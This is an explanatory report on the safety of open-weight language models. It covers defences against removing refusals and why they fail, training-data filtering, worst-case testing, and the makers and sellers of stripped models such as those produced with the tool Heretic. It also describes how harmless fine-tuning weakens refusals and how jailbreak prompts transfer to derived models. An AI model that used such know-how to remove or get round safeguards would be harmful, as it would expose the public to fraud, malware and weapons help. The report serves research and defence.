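Upstream developers might still be able to make refusals harder to remove. During training, they can repeatedly tamper with a temporary copy of the model, measure how harmful the copy has become, and adjust the original so that the same tampering would achieve less. They hope that after many rounds, an attacker will need much more training to remove the refusals. Developers can also try to arrange the weights so that changes which make the model more helpful for harmful tasks also make it worse at everything else. A third approach, called unlearning, is to try to erase hazardous knowledge after the model has acquired it.

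The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps of training at most, according to Casper and colleagues, and most defences fail much sooner. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Inventors tend to test a defence against attacks similar to those they prepared it for, but attackers can use different ones.

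Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks, and most left the average harmfulness score within 0.04 of its level without the defence. Two did better against a deliberately weak attack after the team tuned them to resist it. One of these cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but only got a Llama model's down to 0.41. Such defences would not stop someone who removes safeguards on purpose, but they might help against accidental damage. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that hardened models still held the harmful knowledge, that simple methods could extract it without fine-tuning, and that the hardening generally made models worse at ordinary requests.

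The loss of usefulness can be severe. Of the five hardened Llama models in the Waterloo-led study, the one that resisted tampering best had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the unprotected version. Before any tampering, it scored about 18 per cent on the general test, compared with 45 per cent for the unprotected model. Some of the drop came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer that published such a model would protect very little, because modifiers would choose another base model.

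Lasting safeguards are also in tension with one reason developers publish weights, which is to let other people adapt them. Adapting a model to Swahili involves much the same procedure as making it help with fraud, so a good defence has to permit the first and resist the second when only the training examples differ. Casper and colleagues leave open whether methods applied after the main training can ever remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

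### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove hazardous text from the training data before training. Anyone can still strip the refusals from a model trained this way, but the stripped model will contain less hazardous knowledge. In terms of the safety gap, filtering lowers accuracy without changing compliance.

The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. That figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which also reports that the filtering did not significantly reduce general performance and cites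 similar findings from Anthropic. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

Defences ten times better than the older ones still don't offer much protection. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The need to find good training material on the missing subject might hold an attacker back. Nobody has established how large an obstacle that is, but it would presumably be smallest for a trained biologist, who is also best able to use the result.

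Users can also get around the filter by supplying the missing information with their question. In *Deep Ignorance*, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a document containing the answer. People increasingly connect models to web search, so the filter may be less effective in practice than in a test where the model relies on memory. Filtering would still have some value if models, like people, search better when they already know the subject. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

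Results also vary with the subject and with how the developer does the filtering. OpenAI found its attempt ineffective for the gpt-oss models. Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove most of a technical field, and to work poorly for narrow scientific topics or simple behaviour such as producing offensive text. Computer security is especially difficult because attacking a system takes much of the same knowledge as building or defending one. Filtering is close to useless against ordinary fraud, because a scam letter takes only fluent prose and some familiarity with how banks write to their customers, and no developer will train a model without those.

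Filtering training data can make a model less useful to legitimate users. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, and that loss might matter to a vaccine researcher. Developers also have to filter trillions of words in many languages, and may not learn until the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much. They may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Some researchers have suggested replacing the removed material with false information about hazardous procedures, but models don't reliably stick to it across different questions, and it can distort their answers on related subjects.

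Filtering is nevertheless the most promising technical safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the model still refusing harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute considers it one of the two most important techniques for managing risk from open-weight models, but filtering doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Testing the worst case before release

The institute's other priority is to give auditors full access to a model before its release, so that they can find out how dangerous a malicious modifier could make it. Auditors can measure how often the original model refuses, but this matters little if people will remove the refusals within a week. The auditors therefore need to remove the refusals themselves and then try to make the model as dangerous as they can.

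In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and also tried to add dangerous abilities before the company released the model. They trained one version, with access to web browsing, to be as capable as possible on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained another on hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

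Both versions fell short of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in biology and cybersecurity. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish the weights. The results are good evidence that, in mid-2025, even a well-funded effort to make gpt-oss harmful did not produce a model beyond the company's own limits. They are not evidence about the much stronger models that developers have published since.

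A test like this informs an irreversible decision but does not make the model any safer. Its result can go out of date, because someone may later discover how to get greater abilities from the same weights. Casper and colleagues mention that modest extra training or longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. The developer also has a commercial interest in a favourable result when its own staff do the testing.

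It makes sense to compare a new release with the open-weight models people can already download, but if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a long series of releases could pass this test and still end with a model that no developer would have released at the start. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem as long as the company doesn't move it.

Worst-case testing takes specialist staff and a lot of computing power, and few developers have published results. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew to have been tested this way. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned derivative could hardly afford such tests, so upstream developers would have to run them.

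### Releasing a model in stages

If worst-case testing leaves a developer unsure, staged release gives it more time. The developer first opens the model to a small group, watches what they do with it, and widens access if nothing alarming happens. Until it releases the weights, it can still change the safeguards or call off the release.

Some technical methods fall between releasing a model's weights and keeping them private. A developer can put part of the model on the user's device and keep the rest on its own server, but the two parts must then exchange data for every word the model produces, which slows it down. An attacker might also be able to reconstruct the missing part, and nobody knows how hard that would be for a large model. A developer could instead make the weights run only on approved hardware, but this would exclude many of the people open-weight models are meant to serve.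 Encrypting the weights while still letting people use them is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than a modern chatbot. None of these methods lets the user run the whole model independently, so they can only postpone an open-weight release or replace it.

Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 was simpler. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported the company's announcement that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5 per cent, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.AI tested and strengthened the safeguards while its security partners tried the model in controlled environments.

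The main argument for the delay is that it gives people time to repair security flaws before attackers can use the model to exploit them. Z.AI said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet. Two weeks is too short for every organisation to install the repairs, but a longer delay would have greater drawbacks, because rivals could release first and small research groups outside the circle of partners would have to wait longer.

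Extra time helps much less with the safeguards inside the model, because any refusal training Z.AI added in those two weeks could be removed as easily as the training it already had. The company acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

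## Who makes modified models and who spreads them

The argument for a third category holds only if many of the people who modify and spread models neither work at frontier laboratories nor mean harm. Download records support the first condition. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, companies published about 70 per cent of what people downloaded from Hugging Face up to 2022, but only 37 per cent in 2025. The share from users with no declared affiliation rose from 17 to 39 per cent, mostly in 2023, and has since levelled off. These figures cover popular models of every kind, and some of the unaffiliated users may work at laboratories without saying so.

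Intentions are harder to establish. Fine-tuning a model to translate Swahili gives little reason for suspicion, but the much smaller group of people who remove safeguards on purpose is a harder test of this premise.

### How many stripped models there are

The most detailed count comes from a September 2026 study by 10a Labs. The team searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts already known for stripped models. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 repositories and classified about 30 per cent as false alarms. The other 12,360, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of 3,471 stripped originals, 8,164 compressed copies of these, 547 merges and 178 datasets for malicious use.

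These are counts of repositories, so the same weights posted twice are counted twice. The search covered only one hub, which leaves out Chinese hubs such as ModelScope, private collections and files people share directly. A keyword search could also miss stripped models whose names don't indicate the change.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The choice of model can matter a great deal in this kind of work. When Sokhansanj tested five AI models as graders for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the least reliable agreed with the human grades only 68.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did best, which is mildly reassuring, but grading is a different task from deciding whether somebody removed a model's safeguards based on a repository's description.

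Other counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, six months before 10a Labs stopped collecting. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which can match models whose refusals are intact. The search also reached back into 2023 and excluded image generators. Even with these broad search terms, the total was about 0.4 per cent of the models then on the hub.

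*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, put the number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face at about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. These figures cover only models with that label, which refers to one way of removing refusals, and they presumably include copies as well as originals. The label was new in 2024, when researchers first described the basis of the method, and models whose makers had removed refusals by fine-tuning would not have carried it. Part of the tenfold rise therefore reflects a change of technique. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported more than 6,500 models in July with any of the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". This total is only slightly larger despite the two extra labels, perhaps because many uploaders don't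 fill in the tags.

The repositories in Sokhansanj's collection had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### The makers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published a stripped original. Of these, 61 per cent had published exactly one, and together they account for fewer than a fifth of the originals. Just 22 accounts had produced 31 per cent of the originals, or about 49 each.

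Until November 2025, people who removed a model's refusals by editing its weights had to write code and know something about how language models work inside. Then Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates the process. According to WYSU, the user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, said a laptop costing about $400 is enough for a job that once needed a senior data scientist.

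Heretic increased output immediately. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Makers published an average of about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of automation. The figure of 89 is an average over nearly two years of growth, so the rate just before Heretic appeared was probably higher. Heretic also accounts for only 54 per cent of the originals from early 2026. The rest, about 155 a month if output stayed near the average, is still well above the earlier rate. Some of these may also have been made with Heretic, since a fifth of all originals have no indication of the technique used.

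Heretic's users made an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who removed refusals by fine-tuning. About 49 per cent of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of the fine-tuners, even though the fine-tuners had had much longer to make a second. Easier tools seem to have produced more regular makers, as well as attracting curious people who tried the program once and left.

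Makers mostly modify popular models that can run on home computers. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41 per cent of the repositories in the study. The share of new repositories built on Chinese base models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, and has since varied between 43 and 51 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of this share. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability rather than to a preference for Chinese models. Sokhansanj also found that uploads jumped after major releases. This is evidence for the view that the upstream developer's decision matters most, because the supply of stripped models follows the supply of good base models.

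### Why they do it

Weidmann objects to refusal training on principle and calls it "censorship". Weidmann told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which makes for "a stifling intellectual climate", and also fears that only powerful people will have unrestricted models. Removing the refusals "turns a model into an answering machine", Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. Weidmann sees an AI model as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and expects some criminals to use it as they use other tools.

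Unlike a search engine, these models can egg people on. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the American counterterrorism research consortium NCITE, told NPR that this was the more worrying thing about them. Hunter described a bubbly persona that calls a plan to build a bomb a great idea, and imagined its effect on someone with no other company. The enthusiasm presumably comes from the ordinary training that makes assistants friendly, whose effects remain after somebody has removed the refusals.

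Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for abliteration, is less certain than Weidmann. "I honestly feel a bit torn," Arditi told Stokel-Walker.

Fiction and role-play are another motive for modifying models, though the evidence comes more from the applications people build than from what the models' makers write. Among the applications that 10a Labs found, 76 were for sexual role-play and 16 for sexual storytelling. Most were small personal projects, but the most popular used a model that somebody had fine-tuned for explicit content. Several people on X also said they had used abliterated models to produce pornography, according to WYSU. These users don't need help with fraud, but the common methods of removing a model's refusals to write sexual content also remove its refusals to help with fraud.

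Makers advertise security work more openly than any other motive. Companies hire specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and these specialists need the kind of code that a cautious model refuses to write. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals as legitimate uses, and Hunter suggested that police could simulate terrorist attacks. But one maker quoted by Stokel-Walker describes a derivative of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claims that in tests it produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what somebody types. That description would appeal equally to a hired tester and a thief, and the maker cannot know which of them downloads the file.

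Reputation probably matters too, but it is hard to document. Models on Hugging Face collect downloads and likes, and some makers present a low refusal rate as a mark of quality. One says that its version of GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Makers who publish such figures could be competing for status or giving customers and users useful information.

None of these motives is a wish to hurt anyone. The evidence is limited, though, because a person who hoped to supply criminals would also talk about freedom or research, and only a few of the thousand or so makers have explained their motives. It is reasonable to believe that many makers of stripped models mean no harm, but nobody has measured how many, and everything they have said is also consistent with indifference to harm.

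### Firms that buy and sell stripped models

Some people make or spread modified models for money. Venice.ai commissioned a modified version of a Mistral model, and this version reportedly refuses 2.2 per cent of the time. According to 10a Labs, the company sells access to 144 models, including ordinary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of its uncensored models costs $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and another, for role-play, costs $0.50. It also sells access to a model that somebody stripped of its safeguards with Heretic.

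Venice.ai thus depends on hobbyists for both models and tools, and hobbyists redistribute the model it commissioned. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 77 projects use either the company's paid service or that model. They include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

A start-up called Abliteration removes refusals from models itself. At the end of August 2026 it launched a model based on GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had published the same month, as 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reported. The company offers it for attacking computer systems, testing defences and testing AI agents. Its intended customers seem to be developers who find mainstream models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 too cautious. The company says the model still will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

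Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, found it shocking that American companies could commercialise dangerous capabilities without any oversight. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, warned of a grey market where companies could obtain jailbroken models. Such companies could download a small stripped model for free, but GLM-5.3 is far too large for an ordinary office computer, and a paid service saves the customer from having to run it.

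Selling access to uncensored models still seems uncommon. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to many developers' models. But firms like Venice.ai and Abliteration show that the community isn't made up only of hobbyists. These firms may not intend harm, but they profit from models that don't refuse requests, which gives them a reason to keep refusals out.

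### What other people build

Developers can build applications on stripped models without modifying any weights themselves. 10a Labs searched GitHub for such applications and, from 44,705 candidates, kept 1,643 that used a stripped model, recommended one or had one as the default. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each.

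The study classes 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It calls the other 1,232 ambiguous, because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and classes none as harmless. A program that summarises criminal case files would presumably count as ambiguous if its developer chose an uncensored model because other models refuse to process the contents. An application can also be on the list merely because its instructions recommend a model stripped of its safeguards. Most of the applications have attracted little attention, with an average of about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like".

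The 25 per cent is a share of applications, whose developers are often not the people who removed the model's safeguards. It therefore does not show that a quarter of the people who modify models are malicious. In one case, a single developer built a chatbot for hackers and a malware generator on an older model from Dolphin, a long-running series of uncensored models. The developer made both applications malicious through written instructions, connected tools and interface design, without altering the weights. The model's maker had made this easier but built neither application.

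The timing of the applications also suggests that people care less about how many stripped models exist than about how easily they can install one. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic multiplied the supply of models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Users can install Dolphin models from Ollama's library with one command, and 30 per cent of the applications use models from the Dolphin family. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

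### A few large redistributors

Redistributors usually supply the versions of stripped models that are easy to install. 10a Labs identified at least 1,011 accounts that publish compressed copies of these models, almost as many as there are makers. The two groups are mostly different people, since only 24 per cent of makers also redistribute. 10a Labs found no sign that the groups coordinate; redistributors take what makers have made public.

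There are on average 2.4 compressed copies for every original, but one maker raises that figure. Other people have made about 1,800 copies of that maker's 192 originals, or more than nine each, while everyone else's originals average just under two.

Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies. The largest, with 2,905, takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions. Another, which has since disappeared from Hugging Face, selected models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The smallest describes itself as part of the same team as the largest, so the three accounts may be two operations. Together, those two accounts published 40 per cent of the copies.

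Downloads are also concentrated in a few accounts. In the data behind *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, five accounts served 60.6 per cent of downloads of stripped models, and twenty served 85.8 per cent. (The paper's abstract attributes the first figure to the top 5 per cent of accounts, which would be about 65, but the detailed results show that it refers to five accounts.) These accounts include both makers and redistributors.

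The same paper probably undercounts downloads of compressed models, because Sokhansanj inferred the format from labels that uploaders often leave out. Compressed models made up 47.5 per cent of the repositories but only 10.1 per cent of the downloads, which would suggest that redistributors matter little. That share is hard to reconcile with the 21.5 per cent of downloads that came from the busiest account alone, which mainly publishes compressed copies and is also the largest redistributor in the 10a Labs study. How much of the use of stripped models depends on redistributors remains uncertain.

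Downloads of open-weight models in general are similarly concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that one group that mainly repackages other people's work accounted for 16.4 per cent of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek, the most downloaded of the companies that train their own models, accounted for 9.6 per cent.

More than a thousand accounts produce modified models, and if one maker stops, others can strip the same base model. Redistribution is concentrated enough that the habits of two or three teams affect which models most people find in a convenient form. If one of these teams declined to redistribute certain models, it would make a noticeable difference, at least for a while, even if no one persuaded the makers to stop.

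How long the difference would last depends on how easily someone else could take over. A script can compress a model, and large redistributors owe their position to reliable automation, public request pages and a familiar name, none of which gives them control over the models. One of the best-known early redistributors has already become much less active, yet the supply of compressed copies has kept growing. More than half of new stripped originals now come from a single program, Heretic, but its code is public. NPR reported that Weidmann is working to keep the program available even if the large platforms remove the models people make with it.

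## Safety lost without anyone intending it

People run Heretic on a model to make it refuse less. Fine-tuning the same model on contract law or school mathematics can also weaken its refusals, though the person doing it doesn't intend that. If this happens often, it is the clearest case for a third category of risk, because the developer released a model that refused dangerous requests, the modifier used harmless data, and nobody involved wanted the result.

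In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model from OpenAI, on two public collections of everyday questions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. Both models gave more harmful answers afterwards, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

### How harmless examples weaken refusals

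A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the first few words largely determine whether it will refuse. Refusal training makes openings such as "I'm sorry" more likely after a harmful request. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets consist of questions followed directly by helpful answers, so fine-tuning on them makes helpful openings more likely. Because the same weights handle every request, helpful openings can also become more likely after harmful ones. The examples include no refusals, so nothing in the training corrects for this.

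Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on just 100 examples can make a model give far more unsafe answers. They fine-tuned all the weights of two assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (8 and 7 billion parameters), in five passes over 100 examples from Alpaca. They then sent each model harmful requests, and another AI model judged the answers. The share judged unsafe rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent for Llama and from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent for Qwen. When they used 100 examples from Dolly instead, the share reached 66.9 per cent for Llama and 73.6 per cent for Qwen.

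The researchers also looked for changes inside a Llama model that they had given extra refusal training before fine-tuning it. A model processes a request through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for answering grew earlier and became stronger. Copying the last layer's results from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. The fine-tuned model could apparently still recognise a harmful request but responded to it differently.

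Other researchers had blamed the loss of safety on a few unusual examples in harmless data. To test this, Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples that, by one measure, conflicted least with Llama's safety training. Fine-tuning on these still raised the model's rate of unsafe answers to 52.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for a random 100, so cleaning the data would help only partly. How new the answers are to the model seems to matter more. A small Llama model was much less harmful after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own answers than after they used the answers supplied with the same questions.

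The most dramatic figures come from a harsh form of training that also damaged the model's general ability. After 100 examples, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 69 to 55 per cent. After 5,000 it was 28 per cent, little better than guessing between four options, and few people would publish such a model. LoRA, which trains a small adapter and needs less computing power, did less damage. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama still scored 65 per cent on the knowledge test but gave unsafe answers to 44.8 per cent of harmful requests. This result is more worrying than the most dramatic figures, because the model would seem to its maker to work well.

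### Why the results disagree

Fraser and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two small open-weight models on Alpaca and on Dolly, and harmfulness increased substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset. The size of the increase depended partly on the random starting conditions. With the same data and settings, a Llama model complied with 73 per cent of unsafe instructions in one run and 82 per cent in another.

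A year later, three of the four researchers and a new colleague reached a more mixed conclusion in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on tasks with checkable answers and compared each original model with its most accurate trained version, since a practitioner would probably use that one. The table combines some of their results with the LoRA results from Guo and colleagues. The two groups used different harmful requests and judges, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

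| Source | Model | Harmless training data | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 everyday instructions | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 everyday instructions | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 everyday instructions | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | School mathematics | 9.4% | 11.2% |
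| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Science questions | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | School mathematics | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Fraser and colleagues counted compliance, but a model can comply with an unsafe instruction and still produce something harmless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful content. They also found that a Llama model trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems, so results can differ even when the model and data are the same.

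Some apparent losses of safety are measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model answered harmful requests with single letters, and the AI judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. The model was broken, but answering "C" to a question about explosives doesn't help anyone build a bomb.

Most of these researchers made their own derivatives, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face. On a 100-point safety scale, eight relatives of a small Llama assistant scored 4.9 points lower than the assistant on average, while four derivatives of a small Qwen model scored 0.7 points higher. One of the eight was Meta's own raw model, which had never received the assistant training. Excluding that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Other models in the sample were unsafe by design,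 so these averages do not measure how often accidents happen. Individual results varied widely. A Qwen derivative for coding lost 13 points, while one for operating software tools gained 18 but also refused far more harmless requests.

Training a model to reason at length may weaken its safety particularly severely. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two small reasoning models answered 54 to 58 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 6 to 22 per cent for ordinary small assistants. The reasoning models were not compared with the models they were trained from, so some of the gap may come from differences between the original models.

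### A clinic's fine-tune

Suppose a small clinic wants a model that can answer medical questions on the clinic's own computer, so that patients' details never leave the building. An employee downloads Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and fine-tunes it on 9,502 public questions from medical exams and research papers. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) ran this experiment on a gaming graphics card.

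The employee would probably test the new model on medical questions kept out of its training data and read a few dozen replies. Neither check would include a request that the model should refuse. In Paramkusham's test, the original model failed to refuse 3 of 200 harmful requests, while the medical version failed to refuse an average of about 24 across three training runs. Its score on a test of common misconceptions also fell, from 53 to 46 per cent. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning can reduce safety.

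The clinic could detect the change by giving the model the same requests before and after fine-tuning. Ten requests would be too few, because a model that fails to refuse 11.8 per cent of such requests would still have about a 28 per cent chance (0.882^10) of refusing all ten. Two hundred would make a change of this size obvious. The list should include things a clinic's users might ask, such as which medicines are deadly together, and harmless questions that sound alarming, such as the highest safe dose of a painkiller for a child. The employee should test the exact file that the clinic will run, after any quantization. Testing both versions would produce 400 short answers, which would take perhaps an afternoon to read.

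Whoever tests a fine-tuned model for safety needs to read its answers. Paramkusham first used a program that detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". Fine-tuning a Llama model on legal texts seemed to raise the share of harmful requests it answered from 13 to 70 per cent. But many of the supposed answers were refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the program did not recognise. After Paramkusham fixed this, the rise was from 8.5 to 10.2 per cent.

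Tests of other medical models show how hard it would be for the clinic to guess the result. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to several models. The Llama 3.1 8B assistant gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent, a related medical model to 4.8 per cent and another, UltraMedical, to 61.2 per cent. UltraMedical's figure shows lost safety only if its makers started from the assistant and not from Meta's raw model. By contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety consistently improved in UltraMedical, though it got worse in three other families of medical models.

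*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, provides a cleaner comparison because the parent models are known. Medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3 8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3 32B from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three medical models with general ones from the same families and found almost no difference in overall risk, though the kind of risk changed. Some medical models gave patients less advice on dosing themselves but wrote in a more confident tone.

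### Merging, quantization and narrow training

There is much less evidence on the other ways modifiers might weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A simple merge averages the parent models without favouring the one with better safeguards, so one unsafe parent could make the result less safe. In a small test, Paramkusham experimented with an adapter that was supposed to make models safer, trained on general examples of good assistant behaviour. Most of these examples were helpful answers, not refusals, and on its own the adapter raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma failed to refuse from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent.

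Paramkusham then merged this adapter, at half strength, with adapters for medicine, law and finance. If B₁ and A₁ are the two small tables in the subject adapter, and B₂ and A₂ those in the second, general one, the correct merge adds this to the model's weights:

B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

An earlier version of the program had merged the tables before multiplying them:

(B₁ + ½B₂)(A₁ + ½A₂) = B₁A₁ + ½B₁A₂ + ½B₂A₁ + ¼B₂A₂

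The two middle terms come from neither adapter. The faulty merge also left out part of the second adapter. It increased Gemma's failures to refuse by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the correct merge. So a bad parent can affect a merged model, and a programming mistake can make the result worse. But these were adapters for very small models, so they are weak evidence about merges of complete models.

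Quantization seems to weaken safety most when it is extreme. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, while a 2-bit weight can take only four. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments suggesting that 2-bit models have more safety weaknesses than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. This is mildly reassuring for people who use the common 4-bit versions, but it does not establish that those versions are as safe as the originals.

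Narrow training can also produce broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. This happened in both an open-weight Qwen coding model and OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o. The training data was itself harmful, but a careless modifier might collect bad code or bad advice without noticing.

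A little bad data probably isn't enough to make a model less safe. Paramkusham altered about 60 per cent of the training examples in some runs, adding misleading statements and in some cases wrong labels. The altered data had no consistent effect on refusals or on the test of misconceptions, compared with clean data. This is somewhat reassuring for people with messy datasets, but most of the altered examples still had correct answers. A dataset that teaches the same bad behaviour thousands of times could have a different effect.

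### Flaws that pass from parent to child

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so a child can inherit its parent's weaknesses even if the maker adds none. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when a program refines a jailbreak prompt until it gets past one model's refusals, the prompt works better on that model's fine-tuned children than a prompt refined on an unrelated model. An attacker could therefore refine a prompt on a public copy of Gemma and use it against the clinic's chatbot, even if the clinic never published its own weights.

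A model can inherit flaws only from the models it was built on. If the clinic's fine-tuning introduces a flaw, the original Gemma is unaffected, but models built on the clinic's version may inherit the flaw. A flaw in the original Gemma can spread to every model derived from it. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models underlie a large share of applications, many of those applications can fail together. Warning the makers of affected models requires knowing which models each one was built from.

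### Inexpensive ways to keep refusals

Since fine-tuning seems to leave a model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact, restoring its refusals can be easy. Guo and colleagues reduced unsafe answers to zero with 10 safety examples after the 100-example training, and found 50 sufficient for recovery after the 5,000-example training. A modifier who wants to preserve refusals should include actual refusals in the training data, because general examples of good assistant behaviour can fail. When Paramkusham mixed in thousands of these general examples, the two models that had initially refused most harmful requests became worse, by almost 10 percentage points on average.

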